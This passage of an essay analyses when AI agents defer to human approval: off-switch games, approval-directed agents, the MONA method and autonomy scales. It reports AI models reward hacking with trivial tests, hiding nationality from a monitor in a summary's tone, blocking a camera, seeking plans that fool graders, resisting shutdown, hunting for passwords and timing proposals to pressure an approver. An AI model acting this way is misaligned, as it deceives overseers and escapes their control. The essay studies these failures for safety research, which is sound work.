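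Waiting also takes time. If the delay lowers the payoff by *c*, the drone should ask only when *c* is less than 6 − 14*e*. That limit is 4.6, nearly half the value of a good flight, if the engineer errs 10% of the time, and 0.4 if she errs 40% of the time.

### Why does confidence weaken the case for waiting?

If the drone's software were certain that the route was worth +10, acting immediately would be worth 10, and so would waiting for a perfect approver. Waiting would gain nothing, and any delay or chance of error would make acting better. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the software becomes surer that the plan is good. In this table, a good plan is still worth +10 and a bad one −30.

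| Chance the plan is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect approver | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | None |

If the plan has a 1% chance of causing harm, it is no longer worth asking an engineer who errs 10% of the time. If she refused, the software would calculate that the plan was still about 92% likely to be good and treat her refusal as a mistake.

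Later versions of the game support this point. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals a preference and the robot uses the signal to estimate U. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she is only partly rational, the robot might leave the switch alone, but only if it is uncertain. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two yes-or-no uncertainties: whether the human prefers the action and whether she is rational. The robot again has to weigh its own belief against her reliability.

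Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot becomes less useful if its designer tries to solve the problem by making it permanently unsure of itself. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable to its customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt made it more likely to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

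### What if the system's beliefs are wrong?

All of these calculations use the robot's own probabilities, so a robot that underestimates a risk may not ask for approval when it most needs to. Suppose the low route has a 20% chance of doing harm, but the drone's software puts it at 0.1%. By the software's figures, asking a perfect approver gains only 0.03, so if a short delay loses 0.1, the drone flies without asking. By the true odds, that choice is worth 2, and asking would have been worth 7.9.

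More experience may not correct the error. If the software can represent only photo quality, time and battery use, it cannot represent an engineer who cares about the people on the bank. Each time she refuses a noisy route, it can only treat her refusal as a mistake, so it lowers its estimate of her reliability instead of learning what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues largely accept this. They warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, ask designers to represent uncertainty accurately, and leave the effects of a misspecified model to later work. The advice is sound but hard to follow, since the engineer is needed largely because the designer can't list everything the engineer might care about. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also advises against building AI on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. That would help a drone whose model is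 overconfident about noise, but not one whose model omits noise entirely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the more radical approach of no longer relying on uncertainty. It ranks the system's objectives so that deferring to the human comes before doing the task, and no gain on the task, however certain, can outweigh a loss of deference.

The game also assumes that the human is the system's only source of information about U. If the drone can learn what the department wants from its complaint files, it may do better to read them and decide without consulting the engineer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from it that deference depends both on how well calibrated the agent's beliefs are and on what other information it can get.

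Even a system with good aims and accurate beliefs can have a reason not to wait for approval if it knows something its overseer doesn't. Suppose the engineer's map shows a cable across the low route, but a contractor took it down yesterday and the drone's camera shows clear air. She will refuse the route, so waiting is worth 0 and flying is worth 10. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Garber and others' generalization of the off-switch game, in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. The drone could settle the question of the cable by sending her the picture, but sharing evidence won't be enough when she lacks the expertise to interpret it.

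A drone could also know exactly what the department wanted but not know that a school sports day had moved to the riverbank. Being sure of someone's wishes is therefore not a good enough reason to stop asking her.

### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

In the off-switch game, approval gives the system information about what the human wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that a system could instead choose its actions based on approval itself. His *approval-directed agent*, which he calls Arthur, estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

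An ordinary goal-directed drone recharges because a full battery helps it photograph the piers, while an approval-directed drone recharges because the engineer would rate recharging highly. The two will often behave identically, but the second has no goal of photographing piers that could persist after she stopped wanting the photographs. Nor does it have a reason to use the neighbouring county's access code if she would object, because using the code would get a low rating however much it helped the inspection. Every goal comes from the overseer except the fixed rule of choosing what she would rate highest.

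An approval-directed agent acts on its prediction of how a person would rate each action, so it doesn't have to wait for actual approval. In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur waits only when it expects Hugh, its overseer, to rate "ask Hugh first" highest. Christiano expects this to happen when Arthur might otherwise misunderstand something important.

Christiano claims that an approval-directed agent would fail gently. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, does sloppy work, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from Hugh. Arthur would also let Hugh change its design if Hugh approved of the change. The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good rather than the best moves it could find. Christiano hopes to raise this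 limit by improving overseer and agent together, with each overseer getting help from earlier agents.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, not just which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under its car, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking a short detour, so it drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.999 because it wastes a few minutes, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

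The most serious objection is that Hugh's ratings contain errors, and a powerful search will find them. A commenter imagines an agent that simulates Hugh and tests every possible course of action on him until it finds a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving. Christiano replies that this follows only if the agent searches over whole sequences of actions, which it doesn't have to do. He also suggests making the agent's internal steps approval-directed, so that it does a calculation only if Hugh would approve of doing it. Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for ways to fool him. The commenter doubts that this removes the errors rather than moving them into the internal steps. The doubt seems fair, since Hugh can misjudge an internal step as easily as an external action.

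### Training on approval without later rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, particularly hacks that take several steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow later. An early step that sets up a later cheat therefore gets some of the credit for it. MONA cuts this link. It credits each step only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be:

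credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program then earns 1.0 with easy tests and 0.5 with thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 rather than 1.4. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.9 either way and the program's later reward isn't counted towards it, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests easier for its own program to pass.

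Farquhar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expected the same output. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Although both agents received the same feedback at each step, the MONA agent earned a lower measured reward and its programs did better on the held-back tests.

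In the second experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then used the tone to decide. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

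The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. A MONA agent pushes in one box and stops. When the researchers added random errors to the approval signal, the MONA agent often needed to plan a few steps further to do the task at all. But even with large errors, it did well at some planning length without blocking the camera.

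The result depends on how the overseer forms her approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The hidden signals came back, because summaries that secretly conveyed nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge in advance whether a step looks like a good idea. An engineer does roughly this when she approves a route before take-off, but not when she checks the photographs the next morning. Checking results helps find mistakes, but training on them can teach a system to produce results that only look right.

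MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. It also has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which might mean very small steps for a very capable system.

A MONA agent is safer but performs less well because it can learn only strategies whose value an overseer can see beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent would ever have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited and developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face makes that argument harder to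 accept for today's most capable agents, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the attack.

The published follow-up is modest. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the grid experiment and confirmed the contrast using the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. The MONA agent's approval signal came from a perfect overseer, which no real project has, so Heath replaced the overseer with models trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating.

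The best of these runs produced no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so they may have avoided cheating mainly because they hadn't learned to do much. The question can be studied with little compute, but this experiment doesn't yet show that an imperfect overseer is safe.

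### Plans that only look good

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building any system whose aim is to have its plans rated highly. He considered designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If training succeeds completely, the actor cares about the grader's evaluations, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. For example, if the grader scores plans by how many diamonds they will produce, the actor wants high scores rather than diamonds, and producing diamonds is only one way to score well.

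The danger grows with the number of plans the drone considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would mislead the engineer into rating it higher than any plan they judged accurately. A drone that considers three plans has a 0.03% chance of finding such a misleading plan. If it considers 10,000, the chance is about 63%, and at 100,000 the drone is nearly certain to find one. It then proposes that plan because it has the highest rating, without any separate intention to deceive.

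Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children. A mother could make her son care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard, or she could make him care about working hard. The first child has a reason to study his mother's blind spots. The second walks away from his friends when he notices that their talk about a video game will distract him in class. He may evaluate a few plans along the way, but he isn't aiming for a high evaluation.

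Turner thinks it very unlikely that anyone will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and he doesn't expect a somewhat smarter grader to help much. He applies this criticism to approval-directed agents too, but he worries less about them when they choose from a small set of actions. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects some of the possible paragraphs to be dangerously persuasive.

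Turner objects to a system that pursues high ratings but explicitly exempts the use of ratings to train it, so the argument doesn't apply directly to MONA. Rewarding a child for homework can produce a child who likes learning or one who likes rewards. MONA determines which behaviour training reinforces, but not which of these dispositions the system develops.

Rohin Shah, also the senior author of *MONA*, gave the most substantial reply to Turner. He accepts that a system can exploit a weak grader, but asks how anyone would instil the right values instead. Someone has to judge the system's behaviour during training, and that person can be fooled too. If she rewards the system for putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, that mistake may teach it to value pictures of diamonds, which it would then pursue as energetically as the other system pursues ratings.

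Shah also argues that a grader only has to be good enough that the system can't find its errors. A good grader would see the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and would reject proposals to make the system smarter without improving the grader to match. He thinks one advantage of aiming at evaluations is that people don't have to decide in advance what they want, since an evaluator can answer that the best plan for now is one that helps her decide.

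In the exchange that followed, another commenter pointed out that a system aiming at evaluations has to care about them, and the evaluations have to withstand its attempts to exploit them. A system that values diamonds directly only has to care about diamonds. Shah replied that both difficulties arise because people find it hard to judge a powerful system's plans, and that solving this problem would probably solve both. They eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though the commenter still preferred direct values.

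Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, defends direct values on different grounds. Values guide the search for plans rather than being its target, so they don't have to withstand attempts by the system itself to exploit them. A system that values learning and can reflect on its own thinking will avoid plans that would trick it, because being tricked would mean learning less. It can still make mistakes, and one critic imagines the hard-working child reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible.

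Turner is right about what a wide search for high ratings would find, and Shah is right that good values have to get into the system somehow. Their disagreement matters less for an agent that drafts two or three plans for an engineer to read than for one that searches through millions. But the smaller search isn't automatically safe because, as Shah points out, something has to generate those plans, and it may already favour ones that please the engineer.

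### Accepting approval without seeking it

Suppose one engineer wants her manager's approval for its own sake, while another wants to build a good bridge and accepts that she can't start until her manager signs the drawings. Both wait for the signature, but only the first has a reason to submit a bad design that her manager will like.

The same distinction applies to machines. Suppose the drone can propose either a thorough inspection, worth 10, or a quick flight, worth 3. The engineer has a 60% chance of approving the thorough inspection once she has read about its risks, and a 95% chance of approving the quick flight, which comes with an attractive map. A drone that seeks approval proposes the quick flight because she is more likely to approve it, while a drone that accepts approval as a constraint proposes the thorough inspection because it is better, and stays on the ground if she refuses.

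The constraint also needs to cover how the drone gets its approval. If leaving out the risks would raise the chance of approval from 60% to 90%, the thorough inspection's expected value would rise from 6 to 9. A drone that calculates ahead would then have a reason to mislead the engineer, even though it doesn't care about her approval for its own sake. To remove that reason, the drone has to ignore the chance of approval when choosing its plan and describe the plan as accurately as it can. Following MONA's approach, developers might reward the description for its accuracy and give it no credit for the approval that follows. Treating each click on "approve" as a success, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear developers may do, would instead train the drone to describe plans in whatever way wins approval.

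A confident system also needs a reason to keep to the constraint when it calculates that going ahead would be better. One option is to rank deference above the task, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does. That paper also requires the off switch to work, so that if the assistant waits and the human answers "off", the assistant ends up off. Another option is to train the system to defer. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a disadvantage to any agent that regards its goal as settled, whatever that goal is. But it acknowledges Christiano's reply that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference a stable disposition.

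Requiring approval will sometimes stop a good plan. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and others showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows their literal instructions. In the drone example, the software puts the chance of harm at 1%, and the engineer errs 10% of the time. If the software is right, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth about 8.9, so requiring approval loses about 0.7 per flight. If the true chance of harm is 20%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.6, so requiring approval gains 4.6. The department should therefore insist on approval if it thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the true risk is 20% rather than 1%. The drone can't make that decision for the department, because its calculation assumes the 1% estimate is correct.

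## How do the source of goals and plan approval together set the degree of autonomy?

If the roads department requires the engineer to approve every drone flight, it still has to decide where the drone's goals will come from. It could buy a drone that only carries out orders or one that also proposes its own flights. Either drone would stay on its pad until she approved a flight.

### Four cases

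Since either kind of goal can go with either kind of supervision, there are four combinations.

| | Someone approves the plan | Nobody approves the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ordered the goal | The drone plans the inspection the department ordered and waits for the engineer to accept the route | A coding agent fixes a bug its user reported, without showing the user a plan |
| The system set the goal | The drone sees smoke, proposes a detour and keeps to its route until the engineer answers | The factory robot leaves the production line to recharge |

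A system has the least autonomy when someone else sets its goal and approves its plan, and the most when it sets its own goal and acts without approval. The mixed cases are harder to rank. The coding agent can act without approval, but only towards a goal its user chose. The drone chose to look at the smoke but can't turn until the engineer agrees. The coding agent is the bigger concern for a principal who mainly fears damage along the way, such as a deleted database, while the drone is the bigger concern for one who mainly fears paying for work nobody needs.

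A system can also move from one case to another during a job. When a coding agent hits an access error and starts looking for another password, it adds a goal of its own and follows a plan that its user hasn't seen or approved.

### Genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two kinds of very capable AI that illustrate the same independence. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom notes that either could have a preview function that describes what the AI will do before it acts.

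Both a genie and a sovereign can work with or without plan approval. Suppose a town commands a genie to clean its river, and the genie's method would leave the river dry for a week. The council can object beforehand if it sees a preview, but otherwise it learns about the method only once the river is dry. A sovereign that looks after the river for a century could likewise start each year's work unannounced, or publish a programme every January and wait for the council's vote. If it published the programme but didn't wait for an answer, it would only be giving the council notice. A genie also pauses between commands, but it is then waiting for its next goal rather than for approval of a plan.

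Bostrom considers the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one. A genie can finish the command "Clean the river." An AI told to "keep the river clean from now on" is also following a command, but it will generate nearly all the goals it works on for decades. A sovereign may therefore set most of its own goals even if someone else gave it its ultimate objective.

*Superintelligence 15* places Bostrom's types on two axes, oversight and goal-directedness. Oversight is how much say people continue to have in what the AI does. Goal-directedness is how far the AI acts on a set of preferences instead of following rules or reacting to stimuli. Goal-directedness differs from the source of the goals, because an AI can single-mindedly pursue a goal that people gave it. The summary suggests that oversight and goal-directedness are broadly substitutes, since a machine that people direct closely has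 less need to direct itself. This may well describe what people tend to build, but it doesn't rule out the mixed cases.

One reader of the summary classed industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as present-day genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as present-day sovereigns. The self-driving car seems closer to a genie, because its passenger gives it a destination and it drives there and waits for the next one. It resembles a sovereign only in that nobody approves its route.

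For both types, a preview of a large plan has to leave out most of the consequences. If the AI is wrong about what people value and doesn't know it, it has no reason to mention a consequence they would hate. A preview helps most when the AI suspects that some feature of the plan might bother people but isn't sure.

### Does approval cancel the power to set goals?

A system can have a real say over ends even if a person can refuse every plan it makes. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *agenda-setter model*, published in 1978, shows why. In the model, one party makes a proposal, as a school board does with a budget, and the voters can only accept it or fall back on the status quo.

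Suppose the drone's software can propose how many hours a week to spend watching the far bank for fires. It currently spends 0. The engineer would like 5, and the software's own scoring favours 9. She accepts any proposal that is at least as close to 5 as the current 0 is, which means anything from 0 to 10. The software proposes 9, and she approves it.

She is better off than with no patrol, because 9 hours is four away from her ideal of 5, while 0 is five away. But the drone now patrols for nearly twice as long as she wanted, with her approval. If the software's target were 12 hours, it would propose 10, which is as far from her ideal as 0, so she would gain nothing. A veto guarantees only that she won't be worse off with a plan than without one.

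In general, if the status quo *q* is below the approver's ideal *a*, she accepts anything from *q* to 2*a* − *q*. A system whose own ideal *s* is at least as high as hers therefore gets

min(*s*, 2*a* − *q*)

If the drone already patrols for 4 hours, the engineer accepts only 4 to 6 hours, and the software gets 6. The worse things are without a plan, the more the proposer can get approved. A system could exploit this by submitting its proposal at the last minute, when refusing would mean missing a deadline.

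The proposer also benefits from being able to make no proposal. Suppose the drone already patrols for 7 hours. The engineer would then accept anything from 3 to 7 hours. The software favours 9, so it does best by proposing no change, even though she would gladly approve a cut to 5.

Her position improves if she can do more than accept or refuse.

| What the engineer can do | Weekly patrol |
|---|---|
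| Accept or refuse | 9 hours |
| Change the proposal freely | 5 hours |
| Change the proposal by at most 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Choose between this proposal and a rival planner's proposal of 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Set the goal at 5 hours herself | 5 hours |

If she knows what she wants and can amend the plan freely, she writes in 5. Limited amendments help her less than they seem to. Suppose she can cut the proposed number by at most 2. She could reduce a proposal of 9 to 7, but software that predicts the cut will propose 11. She will then reduce that to 9, because she still prefers 9 to 0. People pad their budget requests for the same reason.

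Asking for alternatives helps only if they come from a different source. The same software could offer her 9 and 10 and make her feel that she had chosen. A second planner that proposes 3 gives her a better option, and if each planner is trying to get its own proposal approved, both can improve their chances by moving towards 5. This is a good argument for the competing planners in Drexler's open agency model, though copies of one planner would have no reason to compete this way.

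If the engineer orders the goal herself, she gets exactly 5 hours, provided the software has no preference beyond carrying out the order. If she asks for "between 4 and 8 hours", software that still favours 9 will choose 8. She also has to think of the patrol herself, and a department might want a system that sets goals precisely because nobody there would have thought of watching for fires.

The model assumes that the approver reads each proposal correctly. If she is so tired that she accepts everything, and the software favours 12 hours, the result will be 12 hours. Approval therefore limits a system that sets its own goals but doesn't reduce it to following orders. How strict the limit is depends on the alternatives and on the approver's attention.

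### Where does approval come in on a scale for AI agents?

Developers usually describe an agent's autonomy with a single level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | Who makes the plan | The user's part in the work |
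|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Calls on the agent for help and approves any action it suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts it and the user edits it | Does some of the tasks and can take over the rest |
| 3. Consultant | The agent drafts it and revises it on request | Gives advice and feedback but can't take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent, which shows the plan but doesn't seek feedback | Supplies passwords and approves consequential actions |
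| 5. Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log and can shut everything down |

The users' titles are a little misleading about plan approval. The user reviews the plan at levels 2 and 3, but at level 4, where the user is called an "approver", the agent goes ahead with a plan the user has only seen. The level 4 user approves single actions, including types of action listed before the work began. A level 4 agent would therefore not suit a company that wants someone to approve the plans.

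Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, so it also doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

The autonomy levels don't specify who set the goal. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, so every agent on their scale starts with a request. A drone that notices smoke and decides to investigate has no obvious level, whether or not it asks first. The user can also be another AI. If one agent invents a task and hands it to a second, the second can count as a well-supervised level 3 system even though no person requested the work.

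This omission is reasonable for a scale of products that people use by typing a request, but it becomes a problem when someone treats level 5 as the most autonomous a system can be. The level 5 agent in the example does research, writes code and produces a finished report without help, but it is still answering the question it was given.

### Can a measure include goals as well?

An engineering approach starts from goals. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), defines an autonomous system as one that can achieve a set of goals under a set of uncertainties without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy *L* is then the product of a measure of the goals and a measure of the uncertainties:

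*L* = *M*(goals) × *M*(uncertainties)

Goals score higher if they are numerous, important or complex. In applying the formula to cars, Antsaklis gives every car a 10 for goals, since each has to handle normal road conditions as well as a human driver would. A car with no automation scores 0.1 for the uncertainty it can handle, so its level is 10 × 0.1 = 1. A fully self-driving car scores 10 for uncertainty, so its level is 10 × 10 = 100.

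The formula allows rough comparisons between systems that do different jobs, but it has no term for who chose the goals. A drone that carries out six assigned inspections scores higher than one that comes up with three equally hard inspections itself and carries them out in the same weather.

Approval is also hard to fit into this measure of autonomy. Antsaklis offers a second version, *L* = *M*(goals) ÷ *M*(interventions), on the assumption that a system that needs less help can cope with more uncertainty. By this formula, a smart thermostat that detects when people leave the house is more autonomous than one they have to turn down by hand. If the department starts requiring a signature before each flight, and this doubles the measure of interventions, the second formula halves the drone's autonomy. The first leaves it unchanged, because the drone handles wind as well as it did before. Principals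 usually require a signature for something they don't trust the machine to do, but the two formulas give consistent results only for interventions that make up for something it can't do.

Some recent frameworks come closer to representing the source of goals. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, treats the origin of goals and tasks as central. A human owns the goal at every level, but the agent takes over at an earlier stage as the level rises. At level 1 it carries out tasks, at level 2 it forms them, at level 3 it breaks the goal into parts, and at levels 4 and 5 it interprets the goal. A system can therefore have much of the power that comes from choosing a goal even when a human gives it one. Suppose a manager orders an agent to keep the warehouse well stocked for December. A level 1 agent buys what is on the manager's list, while a level 4 agent decides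 what "well stocked" means, which could commit the company to millions in purchases.

Another option is to rate goals and independence separately. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as two of five dimensions. The most advanced goal-directed systems form abstract goals, as a tutoring program does when it develops and revises learning objectives for each student. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, keep the same dimensions and define goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. This definition still combines forming goals with achieving them, so an agent that is very good at completing tasks set by others could get a high rating without ever setting a goal.

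### Autonomy, authority and permission

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that keeps computer services running, grades authority by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. Letting a program pick its own diagnostic queries makes it more capable but gives it no authority to change anything. A simple controller that can carry out one pre-approved repair has that authority, even if it can't diagnose a fault. The survey therefore plots authority and capability on separate axes. It also grades what systems did in evaluations, which may be less than their design allows.

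*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates autonomy from permission. A principal sets a ceiling on what an agent may do, and software works out how much of that the current evidence supports. The software can separately tighten permitted actions, spending limits, autonomy, delegation and approval requirements. For example, a trading agent may have permission to trade alone because it did well in tests with calm markets. If the market crashes, those tests are no longer good evidence of how it will behave, so the software might lower its limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

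The scheme also covers approvals that become outdated. For example, the agent might get approval for an order under version 41 of its permissions. If the limits tighten while the order waits in a queue, the permissions move to version 42, and the software rejects the order until it gets fresh approval. Shajari tested the scheme only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker, so its value elsewhere is unproven.

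Its most useful idea for comparing systems is that two sets of permissions can be incomparable. One drone may fly up to 30 metres without approval, while another may fly up to 100 metres but needs approval before each flight. Each can do something the other can't, so neither has strictly more freedom. The same is true of the two mixed cases in the grid. Any scale that gives each system a single number has to rank them anyway, in an order that reflects what the scale's designer cared about.

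### What is wrong with a single scale?

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that the studies did little to help designers. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its work with the operator, and wrongly suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. A drone, for example, may need no help to take off, a little help to follow a route and a lot of help to identify what a photograph shows.

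The board thought the military was underusing proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and returning to base after a lost signal. It wanted designers to decide explicitly which mental tasks the computer should do and which a person should do, and to let that division change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, add that levels of autonomy don't always form an order. A machine can have great freedom from outside control (self-directedness) but little ability to cope alone (self-sufficiency), so a single level can't represent both. A mismatch between the two calls for opposite remedies, depending on which is greater. People who let an incompetent machine act freely trust it too much. NASA made the reverse error with its early Mars rovers, according to Bradshaw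 and colleagues. The rovers could do more by themselves than the agency dared to allow, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail.

Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into self-sufficiency and self-directedness, but this division doesn't settle who set the goal. They treat Luck's view, that autonomous systems generate their own goals, as a belief in self-sufficiency. That isn't a good fit, because a system can set a goal that it needs help to reach. Self-directedness is closer, but it combines the freedom to choose a goal with the freedom to act without asking permission.

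Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption behind most scales that more automation must mean less human control, and puts the two on separate axes. A surgical robot can be highly automated and also give the surgeon finer control of the incision. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing has low automation and high human control because people do it to master the skill. Clocks and land mines are low on both, and land mines show that a machine with little automation can still be dangerous when nobody can recall it.

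This works well for a system as a whole, but any single decision still involves the same trade-off as the choice between Sheridan's levels 5 and 6. For example, the drone must either wait for the engineer before it passes the school or continue without waiting.

The alternative to a level is a profile, which answers both questions separately for each matter. Here is one for the bridge drone.

| Matter | Who sets the goal | What the engineer approves |
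|---|---|---|
| Photographing the piers | The department | The route, before take-off |
| Recharging | The drone, as a subgoal | Nothing, if it uses the department's pad |
| Investigating smoke | The drone | The detour, before it turns |
| Flying near the school | The department | Each pass |

### What are levels good for?

A profile takes longer to write and is harder to compare. Levels are mainly a way to communicate, and their defenders value them for that. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular setting. A developer who combined agents from several companies could then tell what to expect. A team of level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might hardly communicate and be difficult to steer.

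Certificates partly address the Defense Science Board's complaint because they set a maximum level of autonomy and let the agent work at lower levels during parts of a job. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by giving it a set of tasks with no user involved. If it does well enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a user gets more involved in each round until it succeeds. This measures how much help the agent requests to finish those tasks, but an agent that asks only when it is stuck could pass an easy test alone and look like a level 5 system. To avoid this, the tasks would have to include moments when the agent ought to stop even though it could carry on.

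Levels can also mislead people about risk, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money unaided, and a level 4 agent can do the same except that it needs one approval along the way. A safety policy that flags only agents able to earn money unaided would miss the level 4 agent, which is about as risky if its user will click "approve".

Shneiderman quotes Thomas Sheridan, whose ten levels inspired many later scales, as writing in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected". A level is fine as a label if people agree on what it measures. It causes trouble when a buyer or regulator assumes that it also covers something its designers did not address, such as who chooses the goals.

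### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide autonomy into levels and argue against building anything at the top one. The levels measure how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, decides how to use tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it creates and runs new code.

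Mitchell and colleagues argue that each step up the scale gives the agent more control and increases the risks to people. One mistake can lead to a chain of others, an agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and individually safe operations can combine into something harmful. At every level below the top, developers still control what code the agent can use, so they can block some kinds of damage in advance. At the top level, the agent writes and runs its own code without limits, and could override the controls meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

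The evidence comes from a review of research, products and news coverage, organized around values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. The review gives plausible reasons why risk would increase with autonomy but doesn't measure how fast. It also finds that some benefits increase with autonomy, including assistance for users. The argument for stopping below the top level therefore depends mostly on the claim that an agent at that level could escape human control. That claim is much easier to believe after the incidents of 2026 than it was in early 2025, because agents in security exercises got past limits their developers had set.

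The proposal defines full autonomy inconsistently. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table they say only that the model creates and executes new code. By the table's wording, ordinary coding agents would be fully autonomous, including ones that wait for a person to approve every command. Under the stricter definition, a ban would cover only agents that can exceed their limits. That ban would be far easier to defend but harder to apply, because developers may not know that an agent can exceed a limit until it does.

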